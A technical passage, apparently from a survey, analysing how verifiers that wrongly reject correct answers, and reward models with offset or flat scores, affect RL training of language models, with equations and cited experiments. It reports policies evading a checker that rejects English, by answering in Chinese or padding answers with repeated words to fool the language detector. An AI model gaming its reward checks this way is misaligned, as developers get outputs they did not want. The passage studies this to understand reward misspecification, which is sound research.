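To first order, a mathematics update leaves the probability of a chemistry answer unchanged only if the update is at right angles to the direction that would make the answer more likely. Otherwise the answer becomes more likely if the update points partly in that direction, and less likely if it points partly away. If mathematics and chemistry need similar skills, such as careful arithmetic, correct chemistry answers may become more common. The update could also favour habits that work in mathematics but cause mistakes in chemistry.

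Ramesh and colleagues saw a harmful effect of this kind when they trained a model on three families of puzzles in turn, for 240 steps each: Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Zebra (a type of logic puzzle) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). When training moved to a new family, accuracy on the earlier ones fell, by an amount that depended on the order of the families. Much like a rejected domain, the earlier families no longer supplied any reward, but their questions had also left the batch, and the model had already trained on them successfully.

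So the zero-gradient argument settles what chemistry contributes to the update, which is nothing. It leaves open what the update does to chemistry.

### Methods that learn from rejected answers

Because all-zero groups are common, researchers have looked for ways to learn from them. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two methods, RL-ZVP and LENS, that do this without a stronger model. RL-ZVP replaces the zero advantages with values based on *token entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy was when it chose each token. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports that RL-ZVP is meant to give uncertain tokens a high advantage. LENS penalizes a wrong answer more heavily if the policy was more confident in it.

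Both methods assume that if the checker rejects every answer in a group, every answer is wrong. That is often reasonable when the question is hard and the checker is good. It fails in a domain where the checker rejects every answer, right or wrong, and a method that penalizes rejected answers will then penalize correct ones too.

The harm depends on how the penalty varies. If every answer gets the same penalty, the updates cancel on average, as they do with a batch-wide baseline. LENS's penalty varies with the policy's confidence, so it would shift probability from high-confidence answers to lower-confidence ones. In a domain where the policy is already fairly competent, its high-confidence answers are probably more often right, so LENS would lower its accuracy. The effect of RL-ZVP is harder to predict because it depends on whether the policy is uncertain in the useful parts of an answer.

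Yu and colleagues' method, EP-GRPO, compares the policy with the reference model at each token. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, it uses that reward to classify them as successes or failures. In failures, it gives the strongest penalty to tokens about which the policy has become more confident than the reference model. If training on mathematics has made the policy more confident in some correct steps that also occur in chemistry, and the verifier wrongly rejects a whole group of chemistry answers, EP-GRPO would penalize those steps most and undo some of the benefit of the mathematics training.

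*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by introducing NOPO, a method that learns only from rejections. It is for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not, such as a small set of unit tests. NOPO lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones.

It might seem that NOPO would be especially harmful in a rejected domain, but its default version ignores such a domain completely. It multiplies the penalty in each group by

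$$\omega = \left(\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $c$ is the number of accepted answers and γ is a setting with a default of 1. If the checker accepts nothing, ω is 0 and the group has no effect. Xu and colleagues added this weight because penalizing bad answers doesn't tell the policy what to write instead. An accepted answer in the same group at least suggests that the policy can produce something better. They trained a model on a collection of programming problems and tested it on other collections, and the versions with this weight did better than those that penalized every rejected answer regardless of its group.

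Setting γ to 0 removes the safeguard. The method then becomes negative preference optimization (NPO), which penalizes rejected answers in every group. The strength of the penalty depends on how the answer's probability compares with its probability under the reference model:

$$2\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and β is a positive constant. While the policy matches the reference model, every answer has a penalty of 1, and in a rejected domain the pushes cancel on average. Once the policy has changed, the penalty is above 1 for answers that have become more likely and below 1 for those that have become less likely. NPO would then behave somewhat like a KL penalty in the rejected domain. If training in other domains had made correct chemistry answers more likely,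 NPO would make them less likely again.

Xu and colleagues checked whether rejections were reliable. They treat rejections by unit tests and constraint checks as always right, because these test conditions that any correct answer must meet. That holds only if the tests work. A test program that cannot run a certain programming language would reject every correct program written in it. When two language models each judged their own answers to olympiad problems, 95.8% of the answers the smaller model rejected were wrong, as were 97.4% of those the larger model rejected. Xu and colleagues warn that such a judge can reject valid solutions. Even with figures this high, most rejections in a small domain could be mistaken.

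### Filters and task weights

Other methods change which questions enter the batch and leave the zero advantages as they are. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards every group with zero variance and samples more questions to replace it, a step called *dynamic sampling*. In a rejected domain, every group has zero variance, so DAPO discards them all. Suppose that chemistry makes up 20% of the questions and that half of the groups in other domains also have zero variance. To fill a batch of 64 questions, DAPO has to try about 160, including 32 chemistry questions, and the final batch contains no chemistry.

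Dropping the chemistry groups loses no reward signal, because they contained none. But it removes any KL penalty on those questions, which would have pulled the model toward the reference model. Groups from other domains also take their places in the batch, so each update contains more signal from those domains and could have a larger effect on how the model answers chemistry questions.

When training also uses a length or format reward, whether the filter removes a rejected domain depends on how strictly the developers define the filter. In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues discarded any question for which all or none of the answers were marked correct, a rule that would remove a rejected domain. In another, they kept any group whose total rewards differed, even if only because of formatting. That rule would keep chemistry questions as long as some answers were badly formatted, and the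 policy would learn only the format from them.

Developers also filter questions before training starts. Aphale and Liu sampled 16 answers to each candidate problem and dropped the problem if none passed. Pang and colleagues likewise discard questions with a success rate close to zero. A permanent filter could make a temporary fault last longer, because questions removed at the start can't return. DAPO, by contrast, samples new groups at every step, so chemistry questions can return to the batch if the policy learns a required format from another domain.

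Dynamic sampling can create an imbalance even when all the checkers work, because some tasks produce more zero-variance groups than others. Ramesh and colleagues designed MT-GRPO to correct this by giving tasks on which the model does badly more weight and a matching share of the batch. This worked well on ordinary hard tasks. In an experiment with Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles, accuracy on the model's worst task reached 58.8%, compared with 52.6% for DAPO.

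The rule for the weights would treat a rejected domain as a task that needs more and more help. For each task $k$, it computes a score

$$S_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the average reward, $I_k$ is the latest improvement in the GRPO objective, and λ is a positive constant that sets the balance between them. A task with weight $z_k$ then has its *logit*, the number from which the algorithm calculates the weight, changed by

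$$\beta z_k \Big(\sum_j z_j S_j - S_k\Big),$$

where β is the step size. A task gains weight if its score is below the weighted average of all the scores.

In a rejected domain with no other rewards, $J_k$ is always 0. The advantages are also 0, so $I_k$ is 0 and the domain's score stays at 0. If the only other task has an average reward of 0.6 and has stopped improving, and λ is 0.25, that task's score is 0.15. If both tasks start with a weight of 0.5, the weighted average score is 0.075, and the rejected domain gains weight because its score is lower. It keeps gaining weight at every later step as long as the other task's score stays positive, though the increases get smaller as its weight approaches 1. Only a sharp decline in the other task could reverse them.

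Ramesh and colleagues included the improvement term to stop the algorithm from concentrating on a single weak task. A task with a low reward that is improving quickly needs less extra weight than one that has stalled. A rejected domain always looks stalled, so this safeguard doesn't limit its weight. They also tested a version that uses only the rewards and pulls the logits back toward zero. That version would limit the weight, but they found it less effective at helping weak tasks that could improve.

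The part of MT-GRPO that fills the batch would then waste a lot of computation. It keeps sampling questions from a task until it has enough groups with non-zero variance or reaches a limit, which was 10 extra rounds in the three-puzzle experiment. Each round could cover 96 questions with 72 answers each, or 6,912 answers. A rejected domain would never supply a usable group, so at every step that called for chemistry questions, the algorithm would go through all 10 extra rounds and generate and discard up to 69,120 answers. In the actual experiment, it averaged no more than about 2.25 rounds per step. A second experiment had a limit of two extra rounds, which would make the waste much smaller.

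After reaching the limit, the algorithm continues with the groups it has. But as the rejected domain's weight grows, fewer of the sampled questions come from other tasks, and the batch may end up smaller than intended. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that this could lower average accuracy. When they used the weights without the method for filling the batch, the algorithm gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 45% of the usable batch. Accuracy on the worst task rose from 30.3% to 41.9%, while average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.9%. A rejected domain would also take weight from the other tasks, but its own rewards would produce no improvement to offset the loss.

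Ramesh and colleagues say that their reweighting is reliable under verifiable rewards and leave other settings for later work. They base the weights on rewards because the GRPO objective can be zero both for a task the policy always fails and for one it always solves. Rewards distinguish these two cases when the checker is right, but a reward of 0 can also mean that the checker rejected a correct answer. MT-GRPO would therefore give a rejected domain high priority. SEC, a self-evolving curriculum they compared with MT-GRPO, would give that domain low priority because it favours tasks whose advantages are large in absolute terms.

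## Rejections that are partial or that the model can learn to avoid

Most faulty checkers reject only some correct answers, and the policy can learn from the rewards that remain. Experiments on these partial cases help explain what happens when a checker rejects every correct answer in a domain, because they show how many correct answers a checker can reject before training fails and what a policy needs to recover.

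### Random rejection

Rad and colleagues work out how random errors affect learning on a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The average reward is then

$$q = (1 - \text{FNR}) - Jp,$$

and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A correct answer earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by σ, so the gap between their average advantages is $J/\sigma$. Putting this gap into the update gives the rate at which wrong answers become more or less common as training time $t$ passes:

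$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above 0, take over if it is below 0, and have no tendency to rise or fall if it is 0.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Their rule of thumb is that training at a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

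That factor matters here. For a checker that randomly rejects correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the equation implies that training runs at

$$\sqrt{J}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{1-Ja}}$$

times its normal speed, where $a = 1 - p$ is the policy's accuracy. With half of all correct answers rejected, this is 67% of normal speed at an accuracy of 20%, but only 30% at an accuracy of 90%. Random rejection therefore costs most near the end of training. By then, most rejections are mistakes: at 90% accuracy, 45 of every 55 rejected answers are correct.

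The equation also assumes large groups, so it overestimates learning speed when rewards are rare. If the checker rejects 99% of correct answers and the policy's accuracy is 20%, the formula gives 9% of normal speed. In groups of four, most groups would contain no reward, and the average update would be about 1% of its normal size, which is close to $J$. Learning would therefore be roughly a hundred times slower at that stage. As the rejection rate approaches 100%, the time needed to learn grows without limit.

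Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems. They used groups of eight and randomly flipped the verdicts of a unit-test checker. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
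| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The directions match the theory, but the noisy runs with a positive $J$ were still behind the clean run when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended with more training, so the experiment shows that noise slows learning but not that the slower runs catch up.

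In theory, training with a KL penalty settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the reference model. A lower $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to the reference model however long training runs. Gupta and Joshi use this to interpret the noise-correction experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, where random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also had no clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the set-up probably explains part of the loss.

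### Reversed rewards for whole questions

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for selected questions, so that every correct answer to them received 0 and every wrong answer received 1. On those questions $J$ is −1, which is worse than in a rejected domain, where $J$ is 0.

In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B was trained with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, using four rollouts per question, and tested on the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.02%, but training failed when the share rose to 50%.

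A likely reason for this tolerance is that the problems share methods. Sound rewards on 60% of the questions reinforce the same methods that faulty rewards on the other 40% penalize, and the average $J$ is still 0.2. A rejected domain lacks this protection because it has no correctly checked questions of the same kind to outweigh the faulty ones.

Lv and colleagues' explanation is instead that responses with a wrong final answer often contain useful reasoning. To test it, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the policy reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Since the model can gain 65 points when nobody checks its answers, the 72.02% in the flipping experiment is weak evidence that it can tolerate wrong verdicts.

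Other models tolerate less. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped, although an average $J$ of 0.4 should only slow learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference between models using wrong answer keys. For a chosen share of the questions, the experimenters sampled 96 answers from the model and made its most common wrong answer the new key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

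Qwen models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's surprising gains on MATH-500 come mainly from benchmark problems in its pre-training data. On newly generated calculations, the model improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random or incorrect rewards it stayed at its starting level or made small, unstable gains. Lv and colleagues used the general model rather than the mathematics version, so the objection applies to their result only indirectly. It is still a good reason to prefer experiments on newly generated questions.

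It is also unclear whether flipping the verdicts on whole questions harms the policy more than flipping those on individual answers. Lv and colleagues say that flipping individual answers only makes rewards sparser and slows convergence. But Plesner and colleagues' results on programming problems suggest that individual flips do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that, in those experiments, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

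The way group-based algorithms compute advantages could explain this. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping every verdict gives them equal rewards and therefore no update, but flipping a single verdict gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't take its baseline from the group, so this explanation may not apply to their runs. It also doesn't apply to a checker whose only errors are rejections, since it never rewards a wrong answer.

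### Can more compute make up for false negatives?

If noise only slows learning, a developer with a poor checker could compensate by training for longer or sampling more answers. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second option in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates, and then increased the number of answers sampled per question.

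The gap in accuracy persisted, and each increase in rollouts brought a much smaller benefit than the last. This is evidence against Rad and colleagues' hypothesis that extra rollouts and extra steps both speed up progress toward the same end point, though more steps might still have closed the gap. Real false negatives also seem to do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that scored 51.82 with a rule-based mathematics checker's own false negatives and 54.46 after the experimenters corrected them.

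The two studies also differ on which error is worse. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. In Rad and colleagues' coding runs at a $J$ of 0.3, the policy did better with false negatives (16.0%) than with false positives (14.6%).

Rad and colleagues' equation may reconcile them. For a checker whose only errors are false positives, the formula for relative speed is the same as before, with $a$ and $1-a$ exchanged. At equal $J$, the two errors therefore slow training equally when the policy is right half the time. False negatives slow it less than false positives below that accuracy and more above it. At the coding model's starting accuracy of 12.8% and a $J$ of 0.3, the formula gives 52% of normal speed with false negatives and 23% with false positives. The model actually gained 3.2 points with false negatives and 1.8 with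 false positives, which are 40% and 23% of the 8.0 points gained with clean rewards.

This comparison is rough, because the formula describes one question and 12.8% is an average over many. But it explains the coding result better than the long-run rates that Rad and colleagues cite in support of that result. Their theory predicts that, in the long run, the error rate shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only $1/t$ with them, which would make false negatives the worse problem. The theory would also predict the GSM8K result if the models trained on that dataset solved more than half of its problems.

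### Rejection by format

Egashira and colleagues compared random rejection with rejection that follows a rule. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, mainly with DAPO, on decimal sums of three to six terms from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates practice problems. Each run lasted 500 steps and used new questions at every step, so the policy couldn't score well by memorizing earlier ones.

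One rule rejected correct answers that contained the marker that opens a displayed equation in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and a second rule rejected correct answers that lacked it. After training, Egashira and colleagues tested each model on 500 new sums, sampling 16 answers per sum. The table shows pass@1, the average share of answers that were correct.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
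|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The policy can learn to avoid rejection by a format rule, but not random rejection. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, and the checker rejects one because it contains the marker. The other correct answer gets a positive advantage, and the rejected one gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. The update makes answers without the marker more likely, so the checker rejects fewer correct answers as training continues. With random rejection, the false-negative rate stays at 50% throughout training.

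Egashira and colleagues describe all these outcomes as delayed training, meaning that true performance lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level. That description fits Qwen, which finished within 1.5 points of its clean result every time, but it fits OLMo poorly. OLMo ended 13.5 points below its clean result with 50% random rejection, and 8.9 points below under the rule that required the marker.

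With random rejections, the model may have learned more slowly and needed more than 500 steps to catch up. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that random rejection slows learning most at high accuracy, where OLMo's clean run finished. The learning rate also followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates toward the end of the run, so a curve may look flat at step 500 because the updates are tiny, even if the policy could still learn more.

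The 84.6% is harder to explain. Once OLMo writes the marker every time, this checker stops making errors, and the marker was already common in answers from clean training. Lower consistency alone doesn't explain the result, because the model solved only 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 96.2% after clean training. Chance may account for some of the difference. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, the broad patterns were the same but the final level varied modestly.

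They also tested random false positives, and the results bear on the dispute about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. At a rate of 50%, OLMo reached 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives, while Qwen reached 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives. OLMo's result matches what the equation predicts for a policy that spends most of its training above 50% accuracy. Qwen's result doesn't match that prediction, though the difference between its two scores is small.

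Similar delays appeared with two other algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO, and with a small model that had already learned to follow instructions. The gap between the clean and delayed runs was larger with OLMo3-32B, which Egashira and colleagues attribute to stopping training after 250 steps.

### A checker that rejects English

The most extreme rule rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English, even when the sum was correct. Wrong sums received no reward in any language. At first this checker rejected almost every correct answer.

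Both models learned to avoid the rejection. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words into its answers, which caused the detector to misclassify the answers as some other language. For both models, the false-negative rate fell quickly and accuracy on the sums then rose. Egashira and colleagues again classify the result as a delay, longer than the delay under the format rules because the policy had to stop producing recognizable English before it could make much progress on arithmetic.

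Rad and colleagues' theory may help predict how a policy will avoid rejection. When several kinds of answer earn the reward, GRPO tends to concentrate on the one that was most common at the start of training. Qwen's switch to Chinese would fit this theory if Chinese was already its most common alternative to English.

The escapes also had side effects that the accuracy figures don't capture. The ground-truth verifier in this experiment checked only the boxed number, so it counted answers in Chinese and answers padded with repeated words as full successes. A developer who wanted correct answers in English would have little use for a model that produced either.

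### Why a small escape is enough

A simple calculation shows how a policy can recover from such a severe rule. Suppose that it answers 20% of the sums correctly, that the detector classifies 1% of its answers as something other than English, and that these answers are right as often as the rest. The 20% is close to the models' starting accuracy, while the 1% is an assumption. An answer then passes the check with a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The chance that a group of four contains at least one reward is

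$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^4 \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. With 64 groups per step, the policy gets about one informative group every two steps.

That group has a strong effect because its one accepted answer gets a large positive advantage, and the update reinforces the answer's language along with its arithmetic. The choice of language also carries over between sums, so rewarding one answer in Chinese makes Chinese more likely on the others, where it can lead to further rewards.

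The table shows how the signal grows as the habit spreads, with accuracy held at 20%.

| Answers not classified as English | Chance that an answer passes | Chance that a group of 4 contains a reward | Groups with a reward, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 7.8% | 5 |
| 100% | 20% | 59% | 38 |

Even in the 0.1% row, the policy would receive a reward about once every 20 steps, or about 25 times in a 500-step run. Whether that is enough to start the process depends on how far each update moves the policy and whether updates from the rest of the run move it in the opposite direction.

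A checker that randomly rejected 99% of correct answers would start with the same figures as the 1% row, including a $J$ of 0.01, but its false-negative rate would stay at 99%. Even if the policy reached 90% accuracy, only about two groups per step would contain a reward. Under the English rule, a policy that had fully learned to avoid the rejections would have 38 such groups per step while its accuracy was still 20%. An error rate measured before training therefore predicts the outcome poorly.

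In a wholly rejected domain, the first row applies to every feature an answer could have, so the policy never gets even an occasional reward to learn from, however long it trains.

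## Low scores from a learned reward model

A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so it can undervalue a domain without rejecting any answers. Suppose it scores mathematics answers around 2 and chemistry answers around −5, although the policy is equally good at both. Two errors could produce this gap, and they have very different effects on training. The model might take the same amount off every chemistry answer while still scoring good ones above bad ones, or its scores might not separate good chemistry answers from bad ones at all.

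### A constant deduction

Suppose four answers to one chemistry question score −5.0, −4.6, −5.4 and −5.0. Their mean is −5.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.28, so GRPO gives them advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Adding 7 to each score raises the mean by 7 too, so the advantages stay the same. Dr. GRPO and RLOO also compare answers within the group, so a deduction shared by all the answers cancels there as well. The policy learns as much from these chemistry questions as it would if the scores were around 2.

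The same property affects *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which tries to correct for a verifier's known error rates by multiplying each reward by one constant and adding another. If the multiplier is positive, this correction leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the method also had to change how GRPO scales them.

The usual way of training reward models leaves the size of the deduction open. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe, developers typically fit reward models to human preferences with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. This model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

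$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Scores of −4.6 and −5.4 differ by 0.8, as do scores of 2.4 and 1.6, so both pairs give a 69% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Since both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, adding any number to all the scores for that question leaves the loss unchanged. The preference data therefore don't determine whether chemistry scores should be around −5 or around 2. That depends on other things, such as the network's starting weights and how it generalizes from one question to another, so a low average score in a domain isn't necessarily an error.

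The deduction can matter when the software compares a score with something outside the group. For example, it makes the updates noisier with a batch-wide baseline and causes a more serious problem with a fixed pass mark.

### A pass mark turns low scores into rejections

Developers sometimes convert a reward model's scores into verdicts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* did this by giving a reward of 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one. Under that rule, all four chemistry answers above get 0. If every answer in the domain scores below 0, the reward model acts as a verifier that rejects the whole domain. Adding 7 to the scores would make it accept all four answers, which also gives the policy nothing to learn from. In both cases, the ranking of the answers is lost because of a constant offset in the scores, which the preference data don't determine.

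The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejects many correct answers under this pass mark. Gupta and Joshi cite it as an exception to the tendency of model-based verifiers to accept too many answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* tested two reward models on about 1,500 held-out GSM8K questions, changing the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted 2.0% of the corrupted ones. Llama3.1-8B-ORM rejected 32.4% and accepted 21.6%.

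AceMath-7B-RM produced many false negatives and few false positives, as would happen if the pass mark were too high for its scores. It still accepted most correct answers, so it doesn't reject GSM8K as a whole. But if its scores are generally higher on some questions than on others, a fixed pass mark could reject every answer to some questions and accept every answer to others. The test used one answer per question, so it can't show whether the model rejects all answers to certain questions or rejects answers at random.

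The training results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. AceMath-7B-RM has a higher $J$ than Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.59 versus 0.46), and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts faster learning with AceMath-7B-RM at every level of accuracy. But the policies trained with it did worse in all three comparisons.

| Policy and algorithm | Accuracy with AceMath-7B-RM | Accuracy with Llama3.1-8B-ORM |
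|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4% | 76.5% |

If AceMath-7B-RM's rejections were concentrated on certain questions, the policy would have learned little from those questions, which could explain the results. Another possible explanation is that the error rates are different on the policies' own answers. Chance may also account for some of the gap, because the experiments used a single random seed.

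### Scores that barely differ

If a reward model scores every chemistry answer −5, every advantage is 0, as with a verifier that rejects every chemistry answer. But a reward model's scores are rarely identical, and small differences can have a large effect. The table shows the advantages for three sets of scores.

| Scores | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO after a pass mark at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.0 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, +0.4, −0.4, 0 | All 0 |
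| −5.0, −4.6, −5.4, −5.0 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, +0.4, −0.4, 0 | All 0 |
| −5.000, −4.999, −5.001, −5.000 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, +0.001, −0.001, 0 | All 0 |

In the last row, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns differences of a thousandth into full-sized advantages, as it does with a small length penalty. The small constant that software adds to the standard deviation prevents this only if it is large compared with the spread of the scores. The scaling helps the policy learn if the differences still reflect quality, but otherwise GRPO trains on noise.

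That noise won't necessarily average out over many steps. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors can consistently favour some kinds of answer. If its scores don't reflect the quality of chemistry answers but are very slightly higher for long ones, GRPO will train the policy to write longer chemistry answers. In this respect, nearly flat scores can do more harm than a domain-wide false negative.

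Without the division, nearly flat scores slow training down. Razin and colleagues prove this using the *reward variance*, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy would give to a question. Suppose the average reward variance over the training questions is $v$ at the start of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

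$$v^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 10 times longer. This holds for increasing the true reward as well as the reward model's scores. The 2023 bound on the gradient showed only that training starts slowly when reward variance is low, so it was still possible that training soon sped up. The newer proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small.

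The theorem doesn't directly cover a run in which only the chemistry scores are flat. It uses the average variance over all training questions, so if the mathematics scores vary normally, the average stays high and the bound is weak.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly flat scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one can give a much higher score to one good answer and rank nearly all the other pairs wrongly. (This proof is for a simplified policy in which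 each possible answer has its own parameter.)

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Since human judgements are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They then trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons used answers from Pythia rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the models' scores on a common scale. The table shows some of the models.

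| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions), one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. These correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where policies trained with imperfect models stopped improving sooner and sometimes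 lost true reward.

These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO, which does, might have done better with the compressed model because that model ranked outputs perfectly. But scaling up the rewards alone may not be enough. Razin and colleagues warn that this also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and it didn't change the pattern in their preliminary experiments.

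A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models. The best reward model differed from one policy to another. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly equal scores to another's. So whether a domain's scores are flat depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and can change during training.

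### Measured differences between dialects

Two studies of English dialects provide evidence on both kinds of error, though neither trained a policy. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning questions in Standard American English and in African American English, paired with the same correct answer, so any difference in score came from the wording of the question. Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant difference, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models scored the standard version 0.43 higher on algorithm questions and the African American English version 0.14 higher on planning questions.

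Yang warns that biases in reward models can pass into the language models trained with them. But if rewording a question changes the scores of all its answers by the same amount, the change cancels in GRPO. Yang scored only one answer to each question, so the test can't show whether the scores change equally. A bad answer might gain or lose more than a good one, which would affect training.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether reward models still rank answers correctly in African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers with a rule-based program. They then compared how 17 reward models scored the original and translated texts. Every model scored the translated texts lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the models'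 accuracy at picking the better answer, which ranged from 70% to 89% on the original texts, fell by only 4 percentage points on average.

So the models erred mostly by scoring answers lower overall, and their ability to rank answers fell much less. A model's drop in scores was also not closely related to its loss of accuracy. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest drop in scores, 1.03 standard deviations, but lost only 2 points of accuracy, while BTRM-Qwen2-7B dropped 0.49 standard deviations and lost 7 points. The average score in a domain is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy can learn there. Accuracy is a better guide, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are.

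The translation program may have caused part of the drop. When Mire and colleagues used texts written by people, some models scored the African American English version higher and others the standard one. However, these texts were mostly social media posts, and the models scored them without a prompt, so this test differed from the first in more than who wrote the texts.

The deduction also depended on the dialect of the answer. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English answers than to answers in the prompt's dialect. This deduction doesn't cancel if a group contains answers in both dialects. It resembles the pattern-specific errors that Egashira and colleagues studied. A policy could avoid it and keep its reward signal by always answering in standard English, but users who wanted replies in their own dialect would be worse off.

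### Answers that escape the deduction

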